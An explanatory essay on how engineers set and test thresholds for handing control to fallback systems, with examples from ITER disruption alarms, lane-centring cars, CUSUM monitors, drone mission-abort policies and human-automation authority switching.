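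At ASDEX Upgrade, a German tokamak, two runs crossed a density limit, which often precedes a disruption. One run disrupted, but in the other the control system turned off the gas supply and used microwaves to drive a current in the plasma, and the plasma recovered. *Progress in Disruption Prevention for ITER* (Strait, Barr and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to show that an early response can save the run.

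Each response has its own threshold because each does a different amount of harm when it isn't needed. If a needless steering correction does a twentieth as much harm as a needless emergency abort, the rule that justifies an abort at a 2% risk would justify the correction at about 0.1%, provided that the correction works. The system can therefore steer early on weak evidence. If the risk keeps rising, it must start a controlled shutdown while there is still time to finish one. If there isn't enough time, it must fire the pellets.

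Gentler responses also need more information. A single risk score is enough to fire pellets, but the control system must identify whether the plasma is too dense, is tearing or has some other problem to steer it away from a disruption. Strait and colleagues consider this a key challenge for learned predictors, although some models can show which measurements contributed most to the risk. The crew of Air France 447 had a similar difficulty when their screen listed the consequences of a fault but not its cause.

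One predictor may not suit every response to an alarm. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues tuned one version of their network for warnings 30 ms ahead and another for warnings a second ahead. The first worked better close to the disruption, and the second worked better earlier. A control system could run both and use the one-second warning only for mild corrections.

### What ITER requires

ITER's plans have become less strict in some respects since researchers first developed these alarms. Strait and colleagues described a plan in which only about 1% of full-power runs could disrupt and mitigation would succeed in 95–99% of those cases, so between one run in 2,000 and one in 10,000 would end in an unmitigated disruption. ITER is designed for 15 million amperes, and above 8.4 million it might tolerate only one or two severe disruptions in its lifetime. Lehnen (2016), in *Plasma disruption management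 in ITER*, proposed a disruption budget, a running account of the damage, so that operators could change their plans before they used it up.

The project has since adopted a new baseline that replaces the beryllium first wall with tungsten. According to Jachmich, currents of up to about 11–12 million amperes should then decay without melting the wall. The forces still require mitigation from 8–9 million amperes upward, and a successful injection should use up none of the disruption budget. The injected neon must make the current decay over 50 to 150 ms, preferably near the upper limit, because a slower decay creates fewer runaway electrons.

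A perfect alarm would not remove the danger from these electrons. *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (2026) refers to earlier simulations of mitigated disruptions at 15 million amperes, in which the runaway current consistently exceeded one million amperes. The figure is uncertain because those simulations left out the plasma's vertical movement, but it is a strong reason to prefer avoiding disruptions to mitigating them.

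ITER also needs the alarm to help choose the injection. A plasma that already contains impurities can collapse sooner after hydrogen pellets arrive, which may leave too little time for a second injection. Jachmich concludes that the system must choose the best sequence when it detects the disruption. The first injection into an ITER plasma is due in 2034.

### A new machine with no disruptions to learn from

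An alarm for ITER must work before the machine has produced many disruptions to learn from. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues studied this problem by training predictors on data from DIII-D and testing them on JET, which is larger and stores more energy. Their network scored 0.836, while the best older method scored 0.616, not much better than guessing. When they added a small sample of JET runs to the training data, the network's score rose to 0.911 and the older method's to 0.851.

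Strait and colleagues cite tests in which adding as few as two runs from the new machine, one with a disruption and one without, significantly improved a predictor's accuracy. Other predictors performed satisfactorily after learning from a few tens of disruptive runs on a single machine. ITER can collect such examples at low current, where disruptions do less damage. Yoon, Loarte and colleagues (2025) describe a first research phase that includes commissioning the mitigation system. Experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for full fusion power, come later. Warning signs may differ between the early plasmas and those at full power, or after any large change to a machine, so a good average score in one phase does not justify keeping the same alarm threshold in the next.

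Acting on the alarm also makes it harder to improve. At JET, the mitigation system ended many later runs long before any disruption began, and nobody can know which of them would have disrupted. If engineers treat the alarms in all these runs as correct, they may train the next predictor to repeat the false ones, but leaving the runs out of the training data removes many of the most dangerous examples. Engineers at ITER will face this choice almost every time the alarm sounds at full power, because letting the run continue to see whether it disrupts could damage the machine.

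## How engineers derive and test a threshold

At ITER and elsewhere, engineers rarely have enough real faults to set a threshold from experience alone, so they derive it by analysis and then test it. The work has six steps:

1. Identify the transfers of control that could cause harm, and the situations in which a failure to transfer would.
2. Establish what the fallback can do, such as how hard it can brake or steer.
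3. Calculate the time budget and divide it among detection, decision and transfer.
4. Choose the signal, and the value of it, that triggers the handover.
5. Add margins for errors in the calculation.
6. Test the whole sequence, including the fallback and the return to normal control.

The runway calculation behind V1 covers steps 2 to 5 thoroughly, but only for engine failures. Most of the crews that stopped too late were responding to something else, which points to a weakness in step 1.

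### Finding the unsafe transfers

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding commands that could be dangerous. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that it covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, even if no component failed. The Cruise crash was such an accident.

Thomas (2019) divides the method into four steps. Engineers name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands and what information comes back. Next they look for unsafe control actions, and finally they work out how each could happen.

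A control action can be unsafe in four ways, according to Thomas (2013). The table applies them to the command that releases the steering to the driver in a car with lane centring, a system that steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The system does not give it | The lane markings disappear, but the system keeps steering on its last estimate |
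| The system gives it when it should not | The system releases the steering in a bend while the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| It comes too early or too late | The system releases the steering when the car is already crossing the line |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The system releases the steering, then takes it back while the driver is swerving |

Suppose the system releases the steering in a bend because it wrongly registers that the driver is holding the wheel. It detects hands by measuring the force on the wheel, and the driver's knee is resting against it. The sensor measures the force correctly and the software follows its specification, so an engineer who checked the sensor, computer and motor one at a time would find no fault. Thomas says that accidents often occur when a controller's model of the process is wrong, and here the software's model of the driver is wrong.

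The analysis then leads to the requirement that the system not release the steering until two independent signs show that the driver is ready. UN Regulation 157 has a similar rule for Level 3 cars.

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied STPA and two other methods to a generic lane centering system. They analysed disengagement as a separate control action from the steering commands. The study produced five safety goals, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

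STPA shows that releasing the steering too late is dangerous, but engineers need a different calculation to find out how late is too late.

### From a fault to a timing allocation

Suppose that a fault in the lane-centring system makes the car accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², with 0.85 m between the car and the line. If nothing intervenes, the car reaches the line after

√(2 × 0.85 / 2) = 0.92 s.

The fallback cannot wait that long, because it must first stop the sideways movement. If it steers back as hard as the fault steered away, the car moves as far sideways during the correction as it did before. The fallback must therefore start by the time the car has used half of the 0.85 m, which gives a time budget of 0.65 s.

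ISO 26262 tells engineers to divide the interval but gives very little guidance on how to do so, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). One possible allocation, with invented figures, is:

| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the monitor's next sample | 50 ms |
| Take two more samples to confirm the fault | 100 ms |
| Decide and select the fallback | 20 ms |
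| Send the command to the steering | 50 ms |
| Wait for the steering motor to respond | 150 ms |
| Reserve | 280 ms |
| Total | 650 ms |

The same limit applies to the computer's checks on itself. Texas Instruments, which makes microcontrollers, advises setting the frequency of these checks to fit the interval. A memory check that ran once a second would be too slow for this car.

The reserve has to cover errors in the interval itself. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) points out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but usually judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. If they decided that it began when the car was half a metre past the line, rather than when it crossed the line, the budget would grow from 0.65 to 0.82 s.

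If a stronger fault accelerated the car sideways at 4 m/s² and the fallback could still correct at only 2 m/s², the budget would fall to 0.38 s and the reserve would almost disappear. Engineers can prevent this by limiting how hard the lane-centring system can steer, but the system then cannot follow tight bends, so it has to return control to the driver more often.

### Waiting for a second opinion

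The monitor in this allocation takes 20 samples a second, or 72,000 an hour. If 1% of the samples from a healthy system look like a fault, a monitor that reacts to every one of them raises 720 false alarms an hour. If it waits for three positive samples in a row, and the errors are independent, the rate becomes

72,000 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.07 per hour,

or one false alarm every 14 hours. The two extra samples take only 0.1 s. Even so, 100,000 cars that each drove for an hour a day would have about 7,000 false alarms a day between them.

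Errors in successive samples are rarely independent. Low sun that confuses a camera in one image will probably still confuse it 50 ms later. Suppose that the error rate is still 1%, but that half of all false positives are followed by another. The monitor then produces 360 runs of false positives an hour, and a quarter of them last for at least three samples. The result is 90 false alarms an hour, more than a thousand times the estimate for independent errors. To get back below 0.1 an hour, the monitor would have to wait for 13 positives in a row. The last of these would come 0.6 s after the first, and the handover would no longer fit into the budget. Engineers should therefore measure how long false positives last as well as how often they occur.

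Waiting for consecutive positives also delays detection of weak faults. A fault that shows up in half of the samples takes 14 samples on average, or 0.7 s, to produce three positives in a row, because each negative sample resets the count.

The standard alternative is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The monitor keeps a running score *S* and updates it with each sample:

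*S* (new) = max(0, *S* (old) + *z*).

The value *z* is the logarithm of how many times more probable the sample is with a fault than without one. It is positive when a fault makes the sample more probable and negative when a fault makes it less probable. A negative value lowers the score *S* but does not erase the earlier evidence. The monitor raises the alarm when *S* reaches a set level.

For a fault that shows up in half of the samples, a positive sample is 50 times as probable with the fault as without it, and a negative sample is about half as probable. The logarithms of these ratios are roughly in the proportion +6 to −1, so a positive sample scores +6 and a negative one −1. The table compares the three-in-a-row rule with a CUSUM that uses these scores and raises the alarm at 19.

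| | Three in a row | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per hour, independent errors | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| False alarms per hour, half of errors followed by another | 90 | At least 45 |
| Samples needed if the fault shows in every one | 3 | 4 |
| Average samples needed if it shows in half | 14 | About 8 |

CUSUM detects the weak fault much sooner and the obvious one slightly later. It doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors, because it adds up the scores as if each sample were new evidence. A second sensor of a different type helps more, provided that the sun doesn't interfere with it too.

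The alarm can trigger the fallback in stages. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) propose first restricting what the system may do when a threshold is breached. If the breach persists, the system switches to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must approve further actions. They count false alarms and the workload of the people who review alarms among the drawbacks of a low threshold. That workload grew quickly during the San Francisco power cut.

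### Thresholds that change during a mission

So far the threshold has depended on the evidence for a fault. It should also depend on how badly the fault has damaged the machine and how much work remains. Reliability engineers study this as the mission-abort problem.

Suppose that a drone inspecting a power line develops a defect. Let *R*₁ be the probability that it gets home if it turns back now, and *R*₂ the probability that it finishes the job and then gets home. Losing the drone costs *L*, and leaving the job unfinished costs *M*. A drone that crashes before it gets home loses both. Turning back costs *M* + *L*(1 − *R*₁) on average, and continuing costs (*L* + *M*)(1 − *R*₂), so the drone should turn back if

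*R*₂ / *R*₁ < *L* / (*L* + *M*).

If the job is worth as much as the drone, the drone should turn back when the remaining work would more than halve its chance of getting home. The table assumes that the defective drone is equally likely to fail in any minute and that the flight home takes the same time whenever it starts.

| Average time until a defective drone fails | Turn back if *L* = *M* | Turn back if *L* = 9*M* |
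|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | More than 42 minutes of work left | More than 6 minutes left |
| 20 minutes | More than 14 minutes left | More than 2 minutes left |

This rule assumes that the operator knows the drone is defective and cannot change the decision later. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) removes both assumptions. In its model, the system is healthy, defective or failed, and until it fails, the operator can only infer its condition from unreliable signals. After each signal, the software updates the probability of a defect and compares the expected costs of aborting and continuing.

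In the simplest version of the model, a mission has up to three stages. Early on, the drone should abort if the probability of a defect exceeds a threshold. In the middle, it should abort only if the probability is between a lower and an upper limit. Near the end, it should always continue, because finishing takes little longer than turning back. Similar reasoning applies to the alert height for automatic landings.

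The upper limit in the middle stage is surprising because it means a drone that is almost certainly defective should continue its mission. Sun and colleagues explain that such a drone would probably fail on the way home too, so aborting gives up the mission and saves little. This conclusion suits an unoccupied drone, but it would be harder to defend for an aircraft with people on board, where even a small improvement in the chance of survival is worth more than the mission.

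Sun and colleagues tested the policy on a simulated drone that flies 8 km to a power line and inspects it for 135 minutes. Every minute, a warning light shows green or red. It is red 26% of the time when the drone is healthy and 90% of the time when it is defective. They mainly compared the policy with a rule that, like the repeated-sample check, aborts after a certain number of red lights within a certain number of minutes. They chose the best numbers for that rule, too.

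Over 10,000 simulated missions, the simpler rule cost 4.9% more than the optimal policy. It lost the drone in 19.8% of missions, compared with 18.8% for the optimal policy. That difference in losses could plausibly be due to chance if each policy faced its own random missions. In a second test, where defective drones tended to fail either quickly or much later, the simpler rule cost 15.8% more. The optimal policy is therefore most useful when the time since the defect appeared helps to predict the failure.

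The savings do not carry over directly to a real drone, because the researchers made the simulated one unreliable to produce enough failures. They also assumed that turning back does not affect the chance of failure, but a drone with a cracked wing might be safer flying slowly home than hovering in gusts, or it might break up in the turn.

### Choosing between a person and a computer

A drone that turns back keeps the same controller. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses a similar comparison of costs to decide whether a person or an automatic controller should be in charge. In its model, Flip-Team, only one of them has control at a time.

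When the automatic controller is in charge, let *D* be the extra future cost of leaving it there instead of giving control to the person. The model assigns a cost *h* to the attention and effort the person needs to take over, and a cost *a* to the automatic controller for requesting a handover. The person may also try to take over without a request, but in the model this succeeds only with probability *p*. Banik and Hovakimyan call *p* the override propensity. It represents how readily the person intervenes, so it would be low for a tired or overly trusting operator.

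An attempt to take over without a request is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

*pD* > *h*.

If the automatic controller also requests the handover, the transfer is certain. This is worth the additional cost if

(1 − *p*)*D* > *a*.

Taking over without a request is therefore the best choice only if *D* lies between *h*/*p* and *a*/(1 − *p*). Such a range exists only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 when *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2. If *p* is below this minimum, designers should have the system alert the operator rather than rely on the operator to intervene unprompted.

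The person can take control from the computer at will, but the computer can take it back only if the person agrees. Auto GCAS needs the opposite arrangement because it must be able to take control when the pilot is unconscious and cannot agree.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target altitude. Each run lasted three seconds, and they averaged the results over 1,000 random starting states. The simulated person corrected errors faster than the automatic controller but at a higher cost.

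| Strategy | Average cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic controller only | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Person only | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Switch to the person when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than that of the person alone and 11% lower than that of the automatic controller alone. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which contradict its table.

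The error-based rule did worse than either controller alone. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but the rule switched only about half as often as Flip-Team. A more likely reason is that the model's switching penalty grows with the square of the error, so a rule that waits for a large error switches when the penalty is largest.

The experiment is weak evidence about handovers after sudden faults. It included no fault, and the person was simulated and takes over instantly, unlike the drivers in simulator studies. The researchers fixed *p* in advance, at 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the rest. In the published policy, the person tries to override the automatic controller from the start, when *p* is 0.3, although under the paper's threshold this should not happen when *p* is below 0.6.

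In real use, the software would have to estimate *p* by counting how often an operator intervenes when given the chance. Those counts would come mostly from routine operation. An operator who readily corrects small errors then may freeze when an alarm sounds, as the Air France crew's confusion suggests, so the estimate would be least reliable after a sudden fault.

### Testing the fallback

A fallback rarely runs in normal operation, so its defects can go unnoticed for years. Engineers use fault injection to make it run. They disconnect a sensor, corrupt a message or send a wrong command, then check whether the machine recovers.

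When a fault occurs matters as much as its type. A steering fault on a straight road may be harmless, while the same fault during a lane change could use up the whole budget. The tests should also include faults that clear just before the monitor confirms them, and a second fault after the fallback has taken over. Dai and colleagues describe a similar test used by electricity grid planners, who simulate the loss of one component, allow the operators to respond, and then simulate the loss of another.

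Timing tests have to provoke the slowest response. In the steering example, the wait for the next sample averages 25 ms but can reach 50 ms. A test that injected every fault just before a sample would miss the longer waits. The fault may also slow the system down, for example if a broken unit floods the network with error messages that delay the steering command. Engineers therefore measure response times under the heaviest load they can create. The longest time they observe may still not be the longest possible, so they also calculate an upper limit by analysing the program and processor.

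Some failures are too rare to measure practically with ordinary simulation. To show with 95% confidence that a fallback fails less than once in a million handovers, engineers would need about three million runs without a failure. Rare-event simulation needs fewer runs because it makes dangerous conditions more common, then corrects the estimated failure rate for that change.

Suppose that a fallback fails only on a very slippery surface, which it meets in one handover out of 100,000. Engineers could simulate 1,000 handovers and make the surface slippery in 100 of them, which is 10,000 times the real frequency. If 40 of these runs fail, the estimated failure rate is

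(40 / 1,000) / 10,000 = 4 in a million.

Ordinary simulation would need 250,000 runs on average to produce a single failure. But the estimate is only as accurate as the figure for how often the surface is slippery, and the method cannot find dangers that the simulator leaves out.

Finally, engineers have to test the return to normal control. They can clear a fault and reintroduce it a moment later to check that control does not switch back and forth, as it could in the taxiing example. They can also check whether the learned controller kept track of events while it was not in control. If it is still planning from the position where it lost control, its first command could be a sharp turn. They should also test what happens when several sensors give the same wrong value, as iced-up speed probes have done.

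### When the fallback takes over and still fails

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) shows why testing the monitor alone is not enough. Tsai and Hariri injected wrong high-level commands into a simulated car on a motorway, making it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste its limited travel budget. Their monitor checked several steps ahead and replaced a bad command with a fallback that kept the car in its lane and slowed it down.

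The car made 108 runs with faults under each method. It completed its mission in 44% of runs without a monitor, 44% with a conventional Simplex system, which does not check mission goals, and 73% with the new monitor. In a smaller trial of 36 runs per method, where a neural network chose the commands, the new monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

Tsai and Hariri then analysed the 30 runs in which their system had failed. The fallback had activated in all of them.

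| What happened in the 30 failed runs | Runs |
|---|---|
| Fallback activated but was not enough | 30 |
| Car broke a basic driving-safety limit | 24 |
| Traffic was dense | 21 |
| Fault persisted | 18 |
| Monitor detected the problem late or not at all | 9 |
| Car entered a restricted area | 6 |

They conclude that the main weakness was the fallback's limited ability to recover, not detection. This is plausible, since a car that can only slow down in its lane cannot return to a missed checkpoint, and braking in dense traffic can be dangerous. But the fallback activated more than five times in an average run, so it would probably have activated in most failed runs whatever caused the failure. In the nine runs with late or missing detection, a better fallback might not have helped.

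A comparison of prediction lengths supports their conclusion more directly. When the monitor predicted only one step ahead, it detected 97% of the future problems, but the car completed 52% of its missions. When it predicted four steps ahead, it detected 86% and the car completed 72%. The one-step monitor often detected problems too late for the fallback to solve them. Detection rate alone can therefore make a worse system look better, because it ignores how much time the fallback has left to act.

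Looking further ahead might also cause the monitor to reject more good commands. In runs without faults, it rejected 1% of them when it looked one step ahead, 8% at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. All the success rates in this test are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that there were few runs, and this probably explains the uneven pattern. The study used a simple simulator and one cautious fallback, so its percentages are weak evidence about real cars.

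### Worst-case bounds and probabilistic thresholds

Engineers can set a threshold so that the fallback works under the worst conditions they assume, or so that the fallback fails no more often than they can accept. The Simplex systems for taxiing aircraft use worst-case bounds, while the cost rule for fusion alarms uses probabilities.

The camera-loss example shows the difference. The car has 60 m of clear road, and the handover takes 0.37 s, as in the steering allocation. Suppose that the car's deceleration is normally distributed across handovers, with a mean of 6 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and that engineers take 4 m/s² as the worst case.

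| Basis of the threshold | Braking assumed | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 4.0 m/s² | 20.5 m/s |
| Fails in 1 handover out of 1,000 | 4.5 m/s² | 21.5 m/s |
| Fails in 1 out of 20 | 5.2 m/s² | 23.1 m/s |
| Average braking, fails in half | 6.0 m/s² | 24.7 m/s |

A worst-case bound guarantees success in every situation within its assumptions, however often each one occurs. It also lowers performance all the time, so the car drives at 20.5 m/s even on the many dry days when it could safely go faster. The guarantee doesn't hold outside the assumptions; on ice that allows a deceleration of only 2 m/s², the car would still be moving at 14.5 m/s when it reached the end of its known road.

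A probabilistic threshold gives up less performance, but it guarantees only an average failure rate, and it relies on knowing how often extreme conditions occur. Suppose that one handover in 100 took place on a wet road with braking of 4 m/s², a value that has almost no probability under the bell curve. A threshold designed to fail once in 1,000 handovers would then fail more than once in 100. The failures would also cluster, because rain affects every car in a city at the same time.

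Dai and colleagues describe a compromise in which engineers define a set of distributions close to the estimated one and choose the policy that performs best against the worst of them. For the car, the set might include winters with several times the usual number of wet days. Engineers still have to decide how large to make the set. If it is too small, it leaves out the bad winter, but as it grows, the permitted speed falls towards the worst-case figure.

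Engineers can also combine the two kinds of threshold. The car could use probabilities for mild, reversible responses, such as slowing down when rain seems likely, and keep a worst-case bound for the final switch to the fallback. A mistaken forecast of rain would then delay the car slightly, and the bound would still apply if the forecast missed the rain.
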